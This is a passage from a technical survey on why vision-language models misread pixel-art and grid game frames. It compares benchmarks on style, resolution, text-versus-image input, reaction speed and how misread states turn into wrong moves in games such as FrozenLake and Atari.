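Aligning cells with patches makes plain cells hard to count. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) points out that if each cell is a flat colour and its width is a whole multiple of the patch width, every patch contains a single colour and all the borders lie between patches. The individual patch vectors then hold almost no evidence of an edge. A slight misalignment puts some edges back inside patches. Maze cells with a wall or a ghost drawn in them have visible structure, so this should affect them less than plain squares.

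Enlarged pixel art can have the same problem, because each original pixel becomes a flat block. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a VLM to score pixel art in *PixelBench* and enlarged each work to 512 pixels, which turns each pixel of a 16 by 16 canvas into a block 32 pixels wide. They added padding along two sides to break the blocks' alignment with the patches. The model's agreement with human rankings went from 0.528 to 0.532, where 1 is perfect, a change well within the margin of error. The padding did little for judging overall quality, though it might matter more for counting cells.

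Models struggle with some plain grids for reasons that seem to have little to do with alignment. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking could transcribe fifteen grids of 15 by 15 cells, each drawn once with text symbols and once with filled squares and no gridlines. Both versions were images, so they passed through the same encoder. F1 for the filled cells was 29–39% with squares, 34 to 54 points lower than with symbols.

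The models labelled 60–73% of all cells correctly in the version with squares, but between 58% and 89% of the cells in each grid were empty, so marking every cell empty would have scored about as well or better. Writing text labels inside the squares raised F1 to 80–86% for Claude and Gemini, but only to 51% for ChatGPT. Claude tended to report too few filled cells and ChatGPT far too many, while Gemini produced patterns that were not in the image. Models evidently locate a shape much better when they can read it as a character, but most game tiles contain no text.

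### What a sprite leaves out

Even a large, well-aligned sprite may be hard to identify. A photograph of a key shows metal, shading and a shadow, and nearby objects suggest its size. An 8 by 8 sprite has 64 pixels, usually in a few flat colours, and players have learned to recognise it as a key. Hong and colleagues note that on a 16 by 16 pixel canvas, one misplaced pixel changes the silhouette.

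Many sprites could depict several objects equally well. A short yellow bar with a bump at one end could be a key, a torch or a sword. If the frame would look the same with a key or a torch, it gives no evidence for one over the other, and the model will probably name whichever object it expects in that kind of game. Enlarging the frame can't fix this, because the missing information has to come from outside it, such as from a list of symbols in the prompt or earlier frames that show what the object does.

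### Tests on pixel art

Few studies directly test how well VLMs recognise pixel art, and the most relevant ones were designed mainly to measure how well models draw it. For *PixelBench*, which is separate from the other benchmark of that name, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to draw icons of 100 common things using at most eight colours. They then used SigLIP, an encoder of the same general type as CLIP, to match each icon to one of 500 labels. For icons by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, SigLIP picked the right label 87% of the time at 16 by 16 pixels and 94% at 64 by 64, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

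A standard encoder can therefore recognise pixel art of familiar objects, even at very low resolution. The conditions were favourable, though, because each icon showed a single object drawn to be recognisable, and every label on the list described "a pixel art icon". Low scores are also ambiguous. SigLIP recognised only 49% of the 16 by 16 icons drawn by DeepSeek V4 Pro, but this could mean that the drawings were bad.

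Photographs reduced to the same size did much worse. Zhang and colleagues used three algorithms to turn photographs into pictures with at most eight colours, and had SigLIP match each picture to its source among 100 photographs. SigLIP matched 9–18% of the pictures correctly at 16 by 16 pixels and 62–78% at 64 by 64. These figures are not directly comparable with those for matching images to labels, which is a different task. Still, they suggest that good pixel art is readable because the artist has kept the features that identify an object, which an algorithm that only averages and simplifies may lose. The benchmark also includes a test of "pixel understanding", but it supplies the picture as a grid of numbers in text, so it doesn't test how well a model reads images.

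Hong and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 25 existing pieces of pixel art to edit, for example by melting an ice cream or making a character throw a punch. Its edits scored 88.0 out of 100 when it could view enlarged images of the work, and 77.8 when it had to rely on a version made of text characters. Another copy of GPT-6 Astra scored the edits, but its rankings agreed with those of ten people with art training about as well as those people agreed with one another. The strongest current models evidently get useful information from pixel art, at least when it is enlarged and fills the picture.

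Locating something precisely is still harder for models than recognizing it. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current models, including Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, on classic computer vision tasks. Within the same tasks, every model scored 14.0 to 36.4 points higher on coarse answers than on pixel-level ones. The benchmark did not use game frames, but games can require equally precise positions.

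An older test, *GlitchBench* (Taesiri, Feng and colleagues, 2023), used 593 rendered images of glitches, such as a person floating in the air. Most came from real games. GPT-4V, a leading model at the time, identified 43.4% of the glitches when asked what was unusual or wrong. This rose to 64.9% when the researchers asked only for a detailed description, so the wording of the question accounted for part of the failure. Because the test was about strange events, it provides little evidence on whether the rendering made objects harder to recognise.

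### The same content in different styles

Several studies changed an image's style while trying to keep its content the same. This separates the effect of style from that of difficulty better than comparing unrelated images does. The results are mixed.

In *LaViSA* (2026), a test of ambiguous sentences paired with images, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with photorealistic images than with cartoons. *GSM8K-V* (2025), which presents school mathematics problems as pictures, found only small differences between styles, and their direction depended on the model. GPT-4o solved 27.3% of the problems in a Pixar style and 29.7% in a realistic style, while GLM-4.5V solved 28.1% and 25.7%. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) made more realistic versions of 45 cartoon-like images, and the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed the same or fell by up to 2.2%.

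Stronger changes of style seem to matter more. Of the painting styles that *MMDT* (2025) applied to images, Van Gogh's was generally the hardest. *Decomposing Complex Visual Comprehension into Atomic Visual Skills for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that leading models read geometric figures differently depending on the image's style, even though the restyling was designed to preserve the edges needed to answer correctly.

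These results fit the idea that a change of style does little harm as long as objects keep their shading, proportions and detail. A key in a Pixar-style picture, for example, is still clearly a key. The results do not show how much harm pixel art does, because it also removes detail and often makes objects very small.

### New styles or familiar ones

An encoder may recognise a drawing because it learned something general about the object or because it saw many similar drawings in training. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), an early attempt to separate these explanations, removed training images that closely resembled the test images. CLIP still performed well, which seemed to favour general learning, but the training set still contained sketches of other animals and objects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later estimated that at least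 11 million drawings and other renditions remained.

In their own experiment, they removed all drawings from CLIP's training data, leaving only natural images, and the model did badly on drawings. They also varied the size of the training set from 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, CLIP trained only on natural images was about 40% as accurate on most sets of drawings as CLIP trained on the same number of mixed web images. However, models that had seen more natural images needed far fewer drawings to reach the same accuracy.

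In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled which styles were in CLIP's training data and which objects appeared in each style. They tested CLIP on sketches of a fixed set of objects, which appeared in natural images in every version's training data.

| Training images | Accuracy on the sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only natural images | 19.5% |
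| Natural images and several other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other objects | 28.1% |
| The same, but the added sketches showed only objects that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Training on varied styles helped the model with a style it had never seen, but training on that style helped more. Adding sketches of other objects to the training data lowered accuracy slightly when those objects were among the possible answers. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a shortcut, treating any sketch as one of the objects it had already seen sketched.

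Quick doodles were much harder to classify. CLIP correctly classified 50.7% of doodles when its training data included doodles of the same objects, but only 1.7% when the training data showed the objects in several other styles and never as doodles. Inside the encoder, doodles shared fewer features and processing steps with the other styles, so what CLIP learned about an object from photographs or paintings apparently did not carry over to doodles.

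These models were small and trained on far less data than current encoders, and none of the experiments measured pixel art separately. If encoders handle pixel art as they handle sketches, they should recognise a pixel-art mushroom or rocket fairly well, because such icons are common on the web. A symbol that appears in only one obscure game may be more like the unfamiliar doodle. The encoder may recognise the style but match the symbol to the wrong object.

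## How much of the failure comes from unfamiliar images

A VLM may play a pixel-art game badly because it misreads the unfamiliar images, or it may read them correctly but plan badly or answer too late. For example, the FrozenLake adviser's failure to reach the goal doesn't by itself show whether it misread the sprites, chose a poor route or confused its directions.

Each explanation predicts that a particular change to the game will help, so researchers can separate them by making one change at a time.

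| Possible cause | Change that would test it, with everything else held fixed |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar drawing style | Redraw the same states in a style common in the training data |
| Detail too small for the visual tokens | Enlarge the frame |
| Unknown rules | Add a written rulebook to the prompt |
| Weak spatial reasoning in any medium | Replace the image with text and see whether the same mistakes remain |
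| Weak planning | Supply a correct description of the state and see whether the model still chooses badly |
| Slow responses | Pause the game while the model thinks |

Only the first change tests distribution shift directly, and researchers have mostly tried it with questions about still images, not with games. The restyling studies found small effects among polished styles, and realistic rendering seems to matter little too. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (2025) measured how closely VLMs' judgements of street scenes matched people's, using 50 photographs and 50 photorealistic synthetic scenes. The models agreed with people slightly less on the synthetic scenes. The drop was small compared with the differences between questions, and it did not change the ranking of the models. The photographs and synthetic images showed different scenes, so their content may account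 for part of the drop. The result applies more to realistic simulators than to pixel art.

Enlarging Atari frames improved detection without changing the style, so some of the apparent trouble with pixel art comes from the small size of the objects.

### The same state as text and as an image

Several studies have replaced the picture with text, or added a picture to text. A simple model shows what such a comparison can measure. Suppose a VLM reads the frames of a game well enough to play it with probability $r_{\text{image}}$, reads the text version well enough with probability $r_{\text{text}}$, and wins with probability $d$ once it has an adequate reading. Its success rates are then

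$$S_{\text{image}} = r_{\text{image}}\, d, \qquad S_{\text{text}} = r_{\text{text}}\, d, \qquad \frac{S_{\text{image}}}{S_{\text{text}}} = \frac{r_{\text{image}}}{r_{\text{text}}}$$

The comparison is useful because skill at deciding cancels out, but it has three weaknesses. If $d$ is close to zero, both success rates are close to zero and their ratio is uninformative. The model may also misread the text, so the ratio compares the image only with that particular text. Finally, $r_{\text{image}}$ covers everything that affects seeing, including object size, alignment with the token grid and the detail that the encoder loses, so a large gap can show that the model has trouble with images but not that unfamiliarity is the cause.

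Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 17 interactive tasks for *VisGym* and made text versions of four of them, drawn entirely in keyboard characters: a maze seen from above, a sliding-block puzzle, a puzzle about fitting pieces together, and equations made of matchsticks. GPT-5 did better with text on most of these four tasks, often with three to four times the success rate. In the simple model, this would mean that it read the images well enough only a quarter to a third as often as the text.

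The other models did not follow this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with text on one task and worse on another, and its scores on the remaining two did not change significantly. Two open models, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.5V, struggled in both versions, so we can learn little about their vision from the comparison.

On the matchstick equations, all four models did substantially better with the picture. The text version built large digits out of smaller characters with irregular shapes and spacing, which Wang and colleagues suspect distorted the digits. Text can evidently be harder to read than a picture, and a comparison with hard-to-read text understates how difficult the images are for the models.

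Another check in the same study is more directly relevant to unfamiliarity. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 pairs of pictures per task and asked whether the two pictures in each pair looked exactly the same. Each pair showed the start of a puzzle and its solution, and the two pictures always differed.

| Task | Source of the images | Pairs wrongly judged identical |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom-In Puzzle | Real images | 80% |
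| Matchstick Equation | Drawn by software | 57% |
| Colorization | Real images | 18% |
| Jigsaw | Real images | 2% |
| Patch Reassembly | Drawn by software | 0% |

The worst result came from real images and the best from drawings, so the unfamiliarity of drawn images was probably not the main problem. Errors probably depend more on how noticeable the difference is, since moving one matchstick changes very little of a picture. The comparison covers only five tasks that differ in many ways, so it can't rule out an effect of style, but any such effect was smaller than the differences between tasks.

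Showing models a picture of the solution at the start raised success substantially across the five tasks, which suggests that much of the difficulty was working out what the solution should look like. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on the zoom-in and matchstick puzzles when they had this picture. The check also explained this drop. Both models often stopped early, apparently because they misjudged the puzzle as solved.

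People often cite an older comparison as evidence that VLMs can't use game images. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested models on six games, including the grid world BabyAI and the dungeon game NetHack, and scored their progress from 0 to 100. The models received either a text description of the current state or the same description with an image.

| Model | Text only | Text and image |
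|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.6 | 14.9 |

An agent could have ignored the image and done as well as it did without one, so the large drops for GPT-4o and the Llama models mean that the images interfered with their play. This is a different problem from being unable to read an image when it is the only source of information.

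The columns are also not quite comparable, because the second seems to average only five of the six games, leaving out TextWorld, which has no pictures. Both Gemini models scored zero on TextWorld because Google's safety filter wrongly blocked it. Without that zero, Gemini 1.5 Pro's text average rises to 25.2, and almost all of its apparent gain from images disappears. Gemini 1.5 Flash's text average rises to 17.6, which turns its small gain into a loss.

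Paglieri and colleagues suggested that grid images differ too much from the natural pictures on which many VLMs trained. They also offered other explanations, such as training that favours describing images over acting on them, and thought that Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have done better because Anthropic had trained it to use computers. Their experiment did not separate these explanations. In NetHack, the hardest game, OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with about 1.6% progress. The next best model on text alone made about a third as much progress, so unfamiliar pictures can't explain most of the failure there. These models are more than two years old, and their scores don't show what current models can do.

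### Spatial mistakes without an image

If a model makes the same mistakes when it receives only text, unfamiliar pictures can't be causing them. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GVGAI-LLM* with 118 two-dimensional arcade and puzzle games. At each step, the model received the board as a grid of characters, with the meaning of each character, the rules in plain English and the player's position. It had no record of earlier steps. GPT-4o mini won 10.27% of its games and never won on 477 of the 540 levels.

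Stronger models did better on six selected games, but unevenly. OpenAI's o3-mini won 80% of its games of Aliens, 72% of Zelda and 52% of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. No language model won a game of Boulder Dash, although a conventional search algorithm won 56%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning turned off, averaged about 15% over the six games.

Many of the errors were spatial. Models reversed up and down, confused rows with columns, and treated distant objects as neighbours because they appeared on the same line of text. Some walked repeatedly into a wall that separated them from a key. If the game had been played from screenshots, an observer would probably have blamed all of these on errors in reading the image. Placing an object in the wrong location is therefore weak evidence of a visual problem unless the model gets the same location right in text.

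However, text grids also have their own difficulties. A language model receives the board line by line, so on a board 20 columns wide, the cell directly below the player comes about 20 characters later. Some vertical errors may come from this format rather than a general weakness in spatial reasoning. The models were also older than those now in use.

The researchers labelled each object with its row and column to help the model. Over 25 plays of each game with GPT-4o mini, wins rose from zero to two in Aliens and from zero to one in Escape, and did not change in the other four games. Neither increase was statistically significant, but the test could have detected only a large benefit. With no wins in 25 plays without labels, the model would have needed six with them to reach significance at the usual 5% level.

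*lmgame-Bench* offers another way to separate these causes, because researchers can switch its perception, memory and reasoning aids on and off individually. Its tests of 13 models found weaknesses both in extracting the game state from images and in reasoning about space and time, so both explanations can be true.

### Known games against undisclosed ones

Comparing famous games with obscure ones should show whether familiarity matters. *VideoGameBench* seems designed for this, since its test set has seven public games and three that the researchers keep secret. It tested five models from 2024 and 2025, giving them only raw frames and brief instructions. All five scored 0% on all three secret games.

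The models scored almost as badly on the public games, where 33 of the 35 scores were also zero. The exceptions were GPT-4o, which completed 0.9% of Pokémon Crystal, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 4.8% of Kirby's Dream Land. If the two non-zero scores were distributed at random among all 50 results, both would land on public games 49% of the time, so the comparison provides practically no evidence about the effect of familiarity.

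Higher scores would not have shown how much unfamiliar images contribute to failure either. Keeping a game's name secret stops developers from preparing for it, but material about the game may still be in a model's training data. A secret game also differs from a public one in its rules, controls and difficulty, not just its images. A cleaner test would change the artwork of a known game and keep everything else the same.

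The three simple practice games in the same study are more informative. In each game, the model had 250 actions to complete ten targets or levels.

| Model | Click on circles | Drag a circle along a path | Move through mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 60% |

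One of the researchers completed all three games through the same interface, so the interface did not cause the failures. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could locate a circle precisely enough to click on it every time, but they almost never managed to drag one along a path. This suggests they had trouble planning or controlling a movement rather than recognising a shape. The other three models often failed even to click on the circles, although a plain circle is a familiar object.

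Pausing the game while the models thought helped them only slightly, so slow responses were a small part of their problem. With the pause, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the first checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached without one, but no model got past the first checkpoint in any of the three paused games. The software around the model mattered more in at least one case, since Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the very similar Pokémon Blue elsewhere with special tools and hints.

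### Current models when the game waits

Newer models fail for different reasons. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) used AI coding agents to create 100 small games that require quick reactions, such as entering a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. The player sees only screenshots and acts with a mouse and keyboard, so success depends on reading images. The agents also made a version of each game with the same goal and controls that does not require quick reactions.

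| Model | Games that need fast reactions | Counterparts that do not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 1% |

These scores are for the hardest of five difficulty levels. When the researchers also slowed down the original games for GPT-6 Astra, its success rate rose from 9% at normal speed to 17% at a quarter of the speed, 48% at a sixteenth and 57% at a sixty-fourth. Astra solved 75% when the game paused between actions.

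The drawing style was the same at every speed. Pausing cut Astra's failure rate from 91% to 25%, a 73% reduction, so unfamiliar images could have been the main obstacle in at most a quarter of the games. The true share is probably smaller, because that quarter also includes any failures caused mainly by weak planning, unknown rules or awkward controls.

Pausing the game also gives a model more time to examine the picture, so the effects of vision and speed are not completely separate. With the game paused, Astra solved 58% at low reasoning effort and 75% at very high effort. The extra reasoning could have improved its plans, its reading of the screen or both.

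Astra's results with code suggest that misreading the screen was not its main problem. When the researchers let it write programs, it used image-processing scripts to find objects and click on them without waiting for its next response. This raised its score from 9% to 31% on the fast games, but only from 66% to 74% on their slower counterparts. If misreading the screen had been the main problem, the scripts should have helped more with the slower games, although Astra may not have used them wherever they would have helped.

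None of this tests pixel art specifically. The games were new, but their graphics may have resembled ordinary web pages and apps. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra also wrote and checked the games, so the pictures may have been easy for Astra to read. The results show that a leading VLM can handle new, software-drawn games, but it might still struggle with a stranger style.

Aggarwal and Welleck tested several causes of failure separately on GPT-6 Luna, a weaker and much cheaper model, averaging over all five difficulty levels. Pausing the fast games raised its success from 6.0% to 29.8%, and adding simpler controls raised it to 33.2%. In games with an unfamiliar interface, a written rulebook raised success from 11.3% to 16.2% without a pause. This gain is direct evidence that unknown rules cause some failures, because the pictures did not change. Luna still failed at about two thirds of the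 paused games with simpler controls, and these experiments do not show how many of those failures began with a misread screen.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect of speed in 50 tasks, 30 on imitation websites and 20 in games. Along with each screenshot, the models received a text list of the elements they could click on, so this was an easier test of vision. With the clock running, GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, 44% in its best run, and completed 36% of the tasks in all three attempts. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each solved 70% with the game paused, but only 14% and 24% with it running.

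Faster computers would not remove this gap entirely. In a third condition, the game's clock advanced by one second for every 64 tokens the model generated, however long that took. Claude Opus 5 then solved 30% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 34%. A model that writes 640 tokens before it moves loses ten seconds of game time, so the low scores reflect how much the models write before moving, not just how fast the servers are.

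People did better at the games than at the web tasks, and the models did the opposite. People succeeded in 72.0% of game attempts, compared with 31.7% for the best model, and in 7.3% of web task attempts, compared with 52.2% for Astra. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the models every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. The models' lower game scores therefore aren't evidence of bad vision unless they are corrected for speed.

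Tang and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra review the failures that occurred with the clock running and assign one main cause to each. Of the 2,326 failures it labelled, 41.0% involved thinking too long, missing a change on the screen, or misjudging whether to act or wait. Another 20.6% were unfinished attempts with no more specific cause, and 15.8% were errors in carrying out an action. The remaining 22.6% involved misreading a visible image, misunderstanding the task, or faulty logic.

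That figure is a rough upper limit on plain misreading, but not on all visual problems. Clicking in the wrong place counted as an error in carrying out an action, and missing a change on the screen had its own label, which covered 9.0% of the failures. The labels also depend on the judgement of a model that was one of the players.

### Which models the explanation fits

For the strongest current models, unfamiliar images are at most a secondary cause of failure in the games tested so far. GPT-6 Astra solved three quarters of the new games from screenshots alone when the games paused until it responded, and its edits of pixel art suggest that it can also use enlarged sprites. A very small or ambiguous sprite could still mislead it, but a low score in a live game is more likely to come from slow responses.

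The case for blaming the images is stronger for models of GPT-5's generation, though it concerns vision in general rather than unfamiliar images. GPT-5 clearly did much worse when given a picture instead of text. The cause could have been fine detail, precise positions or an unfamiliar style, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes with pairs of real images suggest that detail mattered at least as much as style.

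Small open models fail at so much that the evidence neither supports nor refutes unfamiliar images as the explanation. The two Qwen models solved only 1–2% of the new games even without time pressure, too few to measure the effect of a change in style. Of the models covered here, they are the closest match for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model in the FrozenLake experiment. The experiments that left drawings out of CLIP's training make it plausible that style matters more for such models, but they tested naming pictures, not choosing moves.

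FrozenLake would be a good test of how much unfamiliar images contribute to the failure, because the standard map has only 53 safe cells from which the player still has to move. Researchers could show a model each of these positions as the original sprites, as photographic tiles of the same size and as a text grid, and ask it to locate the holes and choose a move. If photographic tiles removed most of the errors, the unfamiliar style would be the main cause. If only the text grid removed them, the model would have a broader problem with vision. If the model located the holes correctly in all three versions but still moved into them, better images would not fix those errors.

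## How a misread frame becomes a wrong action

A false statement about a game frame does damage only if it affects what the player does. If a VLM falsely reports a hole in a corner of the FrozenLake map that the player never visits, the error has no effect, but the same mistake one cell from the player can end the game. Breaking a single decision into steps makes it easier to see when a misreading matters.

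### The steps of one decision

The harness first supplies a frame. The model reads the frame and forms a symbolic state, a list of objects with their types and coordinates, which it may write out or only represent internally. The model then chooses an action, and the harness converts the reply into a command and executes it.

Every step can go wrong. In the earlier example from the standard FrozenLake map, the player is at row 3, column 3, and there is a hole at row 3, column 4.

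| Step | Correct result | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | The picture shows the current position | The harness sends an old picture |
| Reading | The hole is directly to the player's right | The model places the hole one cell too far right |
| Symbolic state | Player (3,3), hole (3,4) | The model swaps row and column and writes (4,3) for the hole |
| Choice | "Down" | The model picks "right" despite the hole |
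| Command | The player moves down | The harness extracts the wrong word from the reply |

Some prompts make these steps visible. The FrozenLake prompt in *Reciprocal World Models* (2026) describes what the player, ice, holes and goal look like, and defines each move by its effect on the coordinates. For example, "up" subtracts one from the row. The model has to describe the scene before it gives its next move. Anyone checking a lost game can then compare the description with the frame, and the move with the description.

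Errors in the last step are easy to overlook. *AgentVQA* (2026), a test of visual understanding in agents, has a category for replies in which the model identifies the right action in its reasoning but selects another in its final answer. The harness can also introduce errors. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that searches the model's reply for the name of a valid action or a common synonym. If it finds none, it executes the first action on its list, which the model never chose.

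The prompt in *What You Think is What You See* (2026) includes a warning that the player may move at right angles to the intended direction on slippery ice, so a fall does not prove that the choice was bad.

### One misplaced hole

Suppose the model places the hole at (3,5) instead of (3,4). The goal is at (8,8), so moving right or down brings the player closer. The model checks its list, finds no hole at (3,4), and moves right. The player falls in because the hole's listed position is wrong, even though the model's reasoning is sound.

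Swapping row and column is just as dangerous. If the model lists the hole at (3,4) as (4,3), it places the hole below the player instead of to the right, so it may avoid the safe move down and move right into the hole.

In *Simulation to Rules*, Hao, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 a picture of a 4 by 4 FrozenLake map and a list of moves, and asked it to describe the map and predict what each move would do.

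| Row | True map | GPT-5's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start, hole, ice, hole | start, hole, hole, ice |
| 2 | ice, ice, ice, hole | hole, hole, ice, ice |
| 3 | hole, ice, hole, hole | ice, hole, hole, ice |
| 4 | hole, ice, ice, goal | ice, ice, ice, goal |

Two of the listed moves took the player down from the start, first to (2,1) and then to (3,1). GPT-5 predicted a fall at (2,1), as its map implied. But (2,1) is safe, and the player falls at (3,1), which GPT-5 had mapped as ice.

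GPT-5 also couldn't have planned a working route from this reading. The only way to the goal runs through (2,1), (2,2), (3,2), (4,2) and (4,3), and GPT-5 marked the first three of these cells as holes. On its map, both cells next to the start are holes, so there is no safe first move. Hao and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5 misreads a map this badly.

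Many misreadings do no harm. Hao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM to describe six grid games and predict the results of moves. When they changed the games' artwork, the share of completely correct descriptions fell from 95.5% to 82.6%, but the share of correctly predicted results stayed about the same (85.5% and 87.8%). In the box-pushing game Sokoban, the model described only 51.6% of the redrawn boards correctly but predicted 83.4% of the results. The researchers explain that the misread objects were often not involved in the moves.

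Misreading the picture is more likely to cause failure when planning a whole route, because the plan depends on more of the map. Hao and colleagues also built a system in which this VLM helps GPT-4o translate the picture into a formal planning language, and a conventional planner then searches for a solution. The system's success rate fell from 70.0% to 54.1% with the new artwork.

An agent can also record a false fact in its symbolic state when it should record uncertainty. In the Pac-Man study by Wang and colleagues, the agent read 18 of 20 full maps exactly during live play. In the other two, it listed a hidden cell as empty floor instead of "unknown". The lists were in a valid format, so a format check would not have caught the error.

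### A correct reading followed by a bad move

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Unified Multimodal Models*, give an example of the opposite failure. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on 500 expert FrozenLake routes with written reasoning. On one 5 by 5 map, the model correctly listed a trap at (3,2), counting rows and columns from 1, but it then moved the player down to (3,1) and then right, onto the trap.

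The rest of the planned route crossed two more traps that the model had listed, at (3,3) and (4,4), before the model declared that the player had reached the goal. The model could have used the same list to find a safe route of equal length: right three times, down twice, right once and down twice.

Sun and colleagues argue that such errors occur because written reasoning does not explicitly predict and evaluate each action's outcome. One selected example can't establish that, and their broader results have several possible explanations. GPT-5 solved 8% of their FrozenLake maps, the version trained to reason at length solved 44%, and the same version with a tool for running code solved 98%. Code can both measure colours in the picture and search for a route, so the tool may have improved how the model read the map, how it planned the route, or both.

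A model can also state a rule correctly and fail to apply it. Hao and colleagues gave their fine-tuned VLM a new FrozenLake rule under which the player sometimes freezes and misses the next action. The model explained the rule's effect correctly 71.1% of the time, but it never applied that effect when working out the outcome.

*VLAN* (2026), a navigation test, measured how often models failed both to name the right type of obstacle and to predict a successful route. The two models with the lowest success rates, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Molmo2-8B, failed at both in 63.4% and 61.4% of cases, respectively. This fits the idea that misreading causes bad moves, but a weak model could also fail at both for unrelated reasons. Naming an obstacle correctly also doesn't prove that the model located it correctly.

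### What happens when the model gets the right coordinates

To find out whether misreading causes the bad moves, researchers can replace the model's reading with a correct one and see whether it plays better. Baghel and Chopra did this in the same study that tested the effect of enlarging Atari frames. They used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, all released in 2024 or 2025, and compared four kinds of input:

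- **Frame only:** the model sees the picture and chooses an action.
- **Frame and own symbols:** the model first lists the objects it sees with their coordinates. It then receives this list together with the picture and chooses an action.
- **Frame and true symbols:** the model receives the picture and a correct list taken from the game's memory.
- **True symbols only:** the model receives a correct list but no picture.

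The Atari games were Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Baghel and Chopra added two 3D settings, where the correct lists came from the game engine or simulator. In VizDoom, a shooter, the player stands still and shoots approaching enemies. In AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen, the agent collects food and puts it on a countertop.

The Atari games paused at every frame while the model decided. Each run lasted 600 frames, or 300 in the kitchen environment, and each score comes from two runs. A higher score is always better, including among the negative scores in Pong.

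| Setting | Model | Frame only | Frame and own symbols | Frame and true symbols | True symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Claude Sonnet 4 | −16 | −3 | −1 | −14 |
| Pong | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −7 | −3 | −1 | −12 |
| Pong | GPT-4o | −5 | −6.5 | −3 | −14 |
| Breakout | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Breakout | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Breakout | GPT-4o | 7.5 | 8 | 13 | 0 |
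| Space Invaders | Claude Sonnet 4 | 80 | 150 | 175 | 90 |
| Space Invaders | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 80 | 170 | 95 |
| Space Invaders | GPT-4o | 130 | 65 | 185 | 105 |
| VizDoom | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 12 |
| VizDoom | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| VizDoom | GPT-4o | 12 | 8 | 13 | 3 |
| AI2-THOR | Claude Sonnet 4 | −1 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| AI2-THOR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 10 | −3 |
| AI2-THOR | GPT-4o | 7 | 9 | 9 | −1 |

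Adding the true symbols to the frame raised the score in all fifteen rows. Some gains were tiny, such as one extra kill for GPT-4o in VizDoom, but Claude improved from −16 to −1 in Pong and from 0 to 12 in Breakout. The models chose better actions once they no longer had to locate objects themselves, which is good evidence that this difficulty had been holding them back.

The models' own lists helped Claude in all five settings, but helped Gemini and GPT-4o in only two each. The contrast was greatest in Space Invaders, where Claude's score rose from 80 to 150 and GPT-4o's fell from 130 to 65. GPT-4o still had the picture, and the prompt told it to put visual reasoning first if the symbols seemed incomplete, but its misreadings apparently hurt its play more once it had listed them as coordinates.

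Baghel and Chopra attribute the difference to how well each model detects objects. On 100 deliberately difficult frames per game, Claude's average F1 score was 0.715, compared with 0.189 for Gemini and 0.124 for GPT-4o. For overlap between predicted and true positions, where 1 means a perfect match, Claude scored 0.533, Gemini 0.202 and GPT-4o 0.128.

The explanation is plausible but does not fit every result. Gemini's own lists raised its scores in Pong and Breakout despite its low F1. Its lists may have been better in those games, which have far fewer objects than Space Invaders, but the study reports detection scores only as an average over the three games. It reports none for VizDoom or AI2-THOR, so GPT-4o's gain in the AI2-THOR kitchen can't count as evidence that accurate lists help.

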